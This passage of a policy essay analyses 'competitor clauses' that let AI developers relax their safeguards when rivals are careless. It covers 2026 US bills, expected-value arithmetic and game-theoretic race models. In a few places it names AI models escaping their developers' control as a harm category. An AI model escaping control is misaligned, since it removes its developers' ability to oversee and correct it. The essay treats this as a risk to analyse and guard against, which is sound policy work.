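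The FRONTIER Act has more legal weight, but it may not pass. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set duties based on a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. These duties would make it easier to see when a company had lowered its safeguards, but they wouldn't necessarily prevent it from doing so. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Democrat Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add rules on containing models. Depending on their wording, those rules could create a real minimum for safeguards.

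None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Under it, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. This would set a kind of minimum, because a judge could stop a dangerous release whatever rivals were selling. But the government would have to wait until the harm was imminent and then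 prove its case, and most decisions to weaken safeguards would fall far short of that standard.

Critics considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer objected that the draft would make models much harder to block and would set no standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

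Federal preemption of state AI laws would affect competitor clauses even though those laws set no minimum standard. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years. If Congress removed California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks and didn't replace it, the conditions in competitor clauses would again be only promises.

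Amodei's November essay goes furthest. He proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators working inside companies, which would mostly produce information. He also proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and government control over the pace of frontier development. These would restrict what every covered developer may do, including by requiring it to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A competitor clause in a company's framework would not legally excuse it from waiting.

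Such a law would not bind Chinese developers unless their government adopted a similar one. Amodei wants the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports, and he welcomes the White House's plan for a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each government learn of a danger sooner, but it would not require a developer in either country to slow down.

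## How competitor clauses change the value of early detection

Outside Europe, the law in late 2026 leaves developers mostly free to decide what to do after their tests find a danger. How much harm a test prevents therefore depends on the developer's own plans, including any competitor clause. A simple formula separates the parts:

value of detection = chance of detecting the danger × chance of responding × share of the harm the response averts × harm at stake

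Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has an 80 percent chance of detecting a dangerous ability before release, and that the harm at stake is 100 units. Without a competitor clause, the developer always responds to a detection, and the response averts half the harm, so detection is worth 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 × 100 = 40. Now suppose its framework has a clause that cancels the response if a rival already has an equally dangerous model without safeguards, and there is a 70 percent chance that a rival does. The developer then responds only 30 percent of the time, so the value of detection falls to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 12, even though the tests are as likely to detect the ability as before.

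A defender of the clause would object that the response can't avert half the harm when attackers can turn to a rival's model. Suppose it averts only a tenth in those cases. Detection without the clause is then worth 0.8 × (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) × 100 = 17.6. With the clause it is still worth 12, because the developer responds only when its rivals are careful. The clause now reduces the value of detection by 5.6 instead of 28.

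In both cases the loss is 56 (0.8 × 0.7 × 100) multiplied by the share of the harm that one careful developer can avert while a rival is careless. Two people who agree on every other number could still disagree about the clause if they estimate this share differently.

The formula leaves out the developer's cost of responding. Filters and delays cost about the same regardless of what rivals do, but under the defender's assumption they avert 50 units of harm when rivals are careful and only 10 when one is careless. This is a reasonable argument for spending less when a rival is careless, but if 100 units stand for 5,000 expected deaths, the response that the clause cancels would still have prevented 500.

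Real clauses may also cancel only part of a response. If the floor preserves 60 percent of the response's effect, the value of detection rises from 12 to 15.4 when the share is a tenth, and to 28.8 when it is a half. A high floor therefore helps most where the clause would otherwise reduce the value of detection the most.

### How much one careful developer can prevent

The share varies widely with the kind of danger, as shown by the earlier examples of filters, stolen weights and escaping models, each with two equally capable developers.

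| Danger | Share averted by one careful developer | Cost of the clause in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, where attackers can switch to an identical model | 5% | 2.8 |
| Theft of model weights | 40% | 22.4 |
| A model escaping its own developer's control | 50% | 28 |

The defender's assumption of a tenth is therefore generous to the careful developer in the case of misuse, but much too low for theft and escape.

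Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled another danger, which depends on how fast the whole industry moves. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower race is usually safer.

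In the main scenario, the racing developers put half their computing power into this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and face a 6 percent risk. Gan took the 18-month and 75 percent figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations, not estimates. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent.

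The difference comes from how a developer weighs one more month of delay. Under the common rule, developers wait another month if doing so lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 points. A point is about one percentage point of risk when the risk is small. A racing developer waits only if the month lowers the hazard by at least 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from each developer counting only its own third of the danger, and the remaining 7.5 from the prize.

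If only one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This averts about 24 percent of the original risk, though it is only 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. In the example above, a clause that cancelled the developer's response would eliminate a reduction of about 13 percent of the original risk.

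Most of this improvement comes from the careful developer's own model, not from the example it sets. On Gan's figures, the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if the rivals did not slow down. When one of the three developers slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving developer keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

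The percentages depend on invented inputs, and the developers in the model can't change their pace halfway through. But the model helps separate two claims that supporters of competitor clauses sometimes conflate: acting alone achieves much less than acting together, but a fall of 18 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe would still be very valuable.

### Close races make the trigger likely

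The 70 percent chance of a careless rival also varies. For a developer far ahead of the field, it might be 10 percent, because nobody else has a model with the dangerous ability. If a response averts a tenth of the harm when a rival is careless, the clause lowers the value of detection only from 36.8 to 36. In a tight race with several careless companies, the chance might be 95 percent, and the clause lowers the value from 9.6 to 2, a loss of almost four fifths even on the assumption that favours the clause.

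Closely matched developers tend to reach capability thresholds at about the same time, as in the biological tests of 2025, because they use similar methods and amounts of computing power. The leading American companies are usually a few months apart, which is about as long as a developer needs to prepare safeguards.

Suppose a test warns a developer of a dangerous ability three months before release, and its nearest rival will have the same ability in two months. The clause doesn't apply at the time of the warning because no rival has the ability yet. If the rival has released its model without comparable safeguards by the developer's release date, the clause allows the developer to drop the protections it has spent three months building. The developer needed the early warning to build them in time, but the clause gives it a reason to delay until it knows whether it will have to use them.

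### What rivals know about each other

Developers are also most tempted to take risks when a race is close, according to a model that much of the later work builds on. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

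A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it receives 1 minus the "enmity", which measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. With an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and would prefer a nearly 30 percent chance of success to losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where the runner-up could overtake it only by taking no precautions. This leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster.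 With a lead of 0.05, the chance would be 95 percent.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More information can therefore raise the danger. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when every other team is weaker. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes large risks whenever a rival is close behind, which happens more often than a weak team winning. The second row shows that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if losing matters less to the teams. Adding competitors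 usually increases the danger. With four teams instead of two, the 42 percent in the first row rises to 61 percent.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model and applies it to states developing a dangerous military technology. A state that performs better is more likely to win but may still lose, and how much its lead helps depends on the "decisiveness" of the race. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 percent if it is 6, and 99 percent if it is 50.

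They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. They also found that when information is public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is decisive enough, which in their main numerical example, with high enmity, means a decisiveness above about 6.

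It is hard to say how decisive AI development is. In the ordinary market, a company that releases a model a month after its rival still finds customers, which suggests low decisiveness. Decisiveness would be very high if the first company to automate its research could pull permanently ahead. Developers who believe this could happen have more reason to take risks against a close rival, whether or not they are right.

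Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider a race in which the loser's precautions count, as they would if both states ran risky tests. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own safety has less effect on whether its victory turns out well. When neither side knows any capabilities, the enmity is 0.9, and both sides' precautions count equally, the paper's formula gives a safety level 45 percent lower than if only the winner's precautions counted (unless safety is already at its maximum). This case fits AI better than the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, because several companies' models are in use at the same time, so AI developers face this weaker incentive to take precautions.

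A wide gap between rivals can also be dangerous, depending on how hostile they are. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the results as showing that a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

The teams in these race models already know how likely a disaster is and learn about their rivals' capabilities, so the results aren't an argument against testing for danger. A developer's safety report may contain both kinds of information, since a high score on a test of cyberattacks shows rivals how capable an AI system is as well as how dangerous. The race models give a reason to be careful with information about capabilities when a race is close and decisive. But a competitor clause creates a need for that information, because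 a developer can't apply one responsibly without learning a good deal about its rivals.

### How relaxation spreads

Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 10, 10 and 4, and each framework lets its owner drop to just above the weakest rival. The two developers at 10 may then each drop to 5. If both do, then without anyone breaking a promise, the combined shortfall from 10 grows from 6 points to 16.

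If the careless developer then falls from 4 to 2, the others may follow it to 3. If it instead improves from 4 to 10, the other two need not return to 10, because each can now cite the other as the weak rival it has to stay just above.

Matching the average of one's rivals ends lower, although it sounds stricter. Starting again from 10, 10 and 4, the first developer averages its rivals' 10 and 4 and drops to 7. The second averages 7 and 4 and drops to 5.5, after which the first can drop to 4.75. If they continue, both approach 4. Matching the most careful rival would keep both at 10, and would raise the third developer to 10 if it adopted the same rule. The choice of comparison therefore matters at least as much as whether a framework mentions rivals, and Google DeepMind leaves that choice open.

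Relaxation can also start from a mistake. Suppose all three developers are at 10, but the second wrongly believes the third is at 4, and so drops to 5. The first and third developers then correctly see that a rival has weak safeguards, and each drops to 6. If the second developer checks again, it finds the third at 6 and feels vindicated, although its own error caused the drop.

Mistaking a careful rival for a careless one is worse for public safety than the reverse. In the opening example, a rival is careless 70 percent of the time. If the developer also misjudges a careful rival as careless in a third of the remaining cases, it responds only 20 percent of the time, and the value of detection falls from 12 to 8. If it instead overlooks a rival's carelessness, it keeps safeguards that it could have dropped. It may lose customers as a result, but it averts more harm. To protect the public,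 a clause should therefore require strong evidence that a rival is careless and allow no relaxation when the evidence is unclear.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors describe an expensive mistake of this kind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States sped up its own production. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The build-up continued anyway, and by 1965 the American total had passed 1,000.

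AI companies have similar reasons to exaggerate, because a reputation for leading attracts investors and staff. A rival that believes the exaggeration may conclude that the dangerous ability already exists elsewhere and that its own safeguards no longer matter much.

### The escalator clause of 1936

The Second London Naval Treaty, which Britain, the United States and France signed in 1936, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Because Japan refused to join, the signatories included a competitor clause, known as an "escalator" clause, that let any of them exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did. The New Zealand Herald's *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938) described it as a precaution for emergencies, modelled on a similar clause in the London treaty of 1930.

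That earlier clause had already shown how one country's use could lead to another's. Britain invoked it to keep extra destroyers. According to *Naval Freedom*, a New Zealand newspaper report from the start of 1937, Japan then invoked it to keep 15,000 tons of over-age submarines. Observers saw this as a reply to the United States' objection to counting some of the extra destroyer tonnage as submarines.

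British diplomats understood the danger in the 1936 version. A 1937 US State Department telegram records their plan to ask Japan to accept the 14-inch limit, and to do nothing that would make other powers invoke the clause and "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan did not accept the limit.

The signatories also had trouble finding out what Japan was building. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, accusations of breaking the limits needed solid evidence, which was unavailable, and the clause was the democracies' way of hedging. In early 1938 the three powers asked Japan to assure them that it was keeping within the limits, but Japan refused to disclose its plans. Britain and the United States invoked the clause that spring.

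*Navy Strength*, a newspaper report of 2 April 1938, says Japan refused on the grounds that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy. Japanese naval circles added that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others actually exceeded 35,000 tons. France said it would keep to the limit unless another European power exceeded it.

The suspicion was correct, as Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato in November 1937, with 18-inch guns and a displacement of about 64,000 tons. In June 1938 the three signatories agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons, so the clause led them to raise the limit rather than remove it. But Britain and the United States had acted on Japan's refusal to answer, and they would have had the same grounds if Japan had been hiding a weak fleet.

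AI developers that are behind can also make Japan's argument for secrecy. Their secrecy alone shouldn't trigger OpenAI's clause, but it can release Anthropic from its promise to match careful rivals. France's position was that it would respond only to the countries whose ships threatened it most directly. A developer could usefully restrict its clause in a similar way, to models that attackers could really use in place of its own.

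The naval clause had a better justification than most competitor clauses in AI, because a country could defend itself against a rival's bigger battleship by building one too. Developers don't protect anyone from a rival's unfiltered model by switching off their own filters.

### When conditional promises keep rivals careful

Making a developer's conduct depend on a rival's can also support restraint, if the rival has something to lose. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which means advancing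 no faster than safety research.

Whether firms race or pace themselves depends mostly on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger as a single rate, the effective hazard. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. Then permanent pacing is impossible if the hazard is below 0.5, because either firm would do better by racing. Above 1, it no longer makes sense for both firms to race unconditionally, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may end up either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

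In this middle range, each firm can promise to pace as long as its rival does and to race forever if the rival stops. If the firms earn more by pacing together than by racing together, this threat is enough to keep both careful. The promise is a competitor clause with a clear trigger and no floor on safeguards, but neither firm has to invoke it.

This gives early detection a value that the formula at the start leaves out. The firms in the model know the hazard, but real developers have to estimate it. If a test convinced both developers that the hazard was 0.7 and not 0.3, pacing would become possible. The rival has to see and believe the finding, so a developer that shares its evidence of danger may achieve more than one that quietly installs filters.

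The threat to race works in the model because racing takes the other firm's profits and exposes it to disaster. Removing misuse filters is a much weaker threat. A company that already sells an unfiltered AI system loses a selling point when its competitor does the same, but the danger to it rises only slightly. Conditional promises about the speed of development are therefore more likely to keep rivals careful than conditional promises about filters.

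Secrecy weakens even the stronger threat. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that see each other's models only after a delay, as when a developer uses a model internally for months before releasing it. A firm that cheats can build a lead during the delay. Pacing breaks down if the hazard is in the middle range and the delay is too long, but it survives any delay if the hazard is high enough.

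*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar idea to two countries that agree to pause. The agreement can last as long as each side still has time to discover and answer a secret advance, and the monitoring this requires costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up. In the main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start but less than 6 after two years. The agreement can hold for only 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start.

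Close rivals have less time to react. If the country that is six months behind has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures are also illustrative, and both countries could still race in every case. But the figures suggest that companies a few months apart would need to check on one another quickly and often, which no published competitor clause provides for.

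Promises that carry penalties can have some of the same effects. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues simulated a population of developers who copy whichever strategies succeed. Unsafe work is cheaper and faster, but a developer that wins by it may lose everything in a disaster. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, unsafe work tends to spread even though developers would do better if everyone worked safely.

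Han and his co-authors then let pairs of developers commit to safety before they start. One strategy is to work safely only if the other developer also commits, and to slow that developer down as punishment if it breaks its commitment. This strategy became dominant in the lower part of the dangerous range. Where punishment was less effective, some developers made the commitment and then broke it.

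The strategy resembles refusing to adopt safeguards unless competitors do too, so such a refusal isn't always harmful. But the strategy worked because the developers could make a binding agreement and punish anyone who broke it, and a published framework doesn't bind competitors or punish them. The simulated disaster also harmed only the developer that had taken the risk. Real developers have less reason to cooperate, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

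Some evidence suggests that people's choices in such races depend on their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), volunteers played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development each round. Safe work moved a player one step forward and unsafe work one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

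The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. In an analysis they had not planned, the opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of whether a player chose unsafe work. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of choosing unsafe work nearly doubled after the opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker.

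Volunteers playing for small sums are a poor substitute for executives with safety teams and investors, but the result is still a concern for anyone who relies on early detection. Players changed their behavior little when the risk was higher, but a great deal when their opponent was careless. If developers react in the same way, news that a rival has dropped its safeguards could influence their decisions more than a worrying test result, even where no competitor clause exists.

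A conditional promise can also lead several developers to act on one developer's warning. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a scheme in which one outside auditor tests the frontier models of every participating company, and each company pauses certain work if any participant's model fails. Each company's response still depends on its rivals, but a rival's failure now leads it to take more precautions.

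Suppose two companies whose models have the same dangerous ability join the scheme, and the auditor has an independent 80 percent chance of detecting it in each model. The chance of detecting it at least once is 96 percent (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). Both companies then respond, and if this averts half the harm, detection is worth 48, compared with 40 for a single developer without a competitor clause and 12 for a single developer with one. The advantage shrinks if the same flaw in the tests makes the auditor miss the danger in both models, or if a careless third company doesn't join. The scheme also has the same antitrust problem as joint pauses, because one company's failed test would hold back another company's products.
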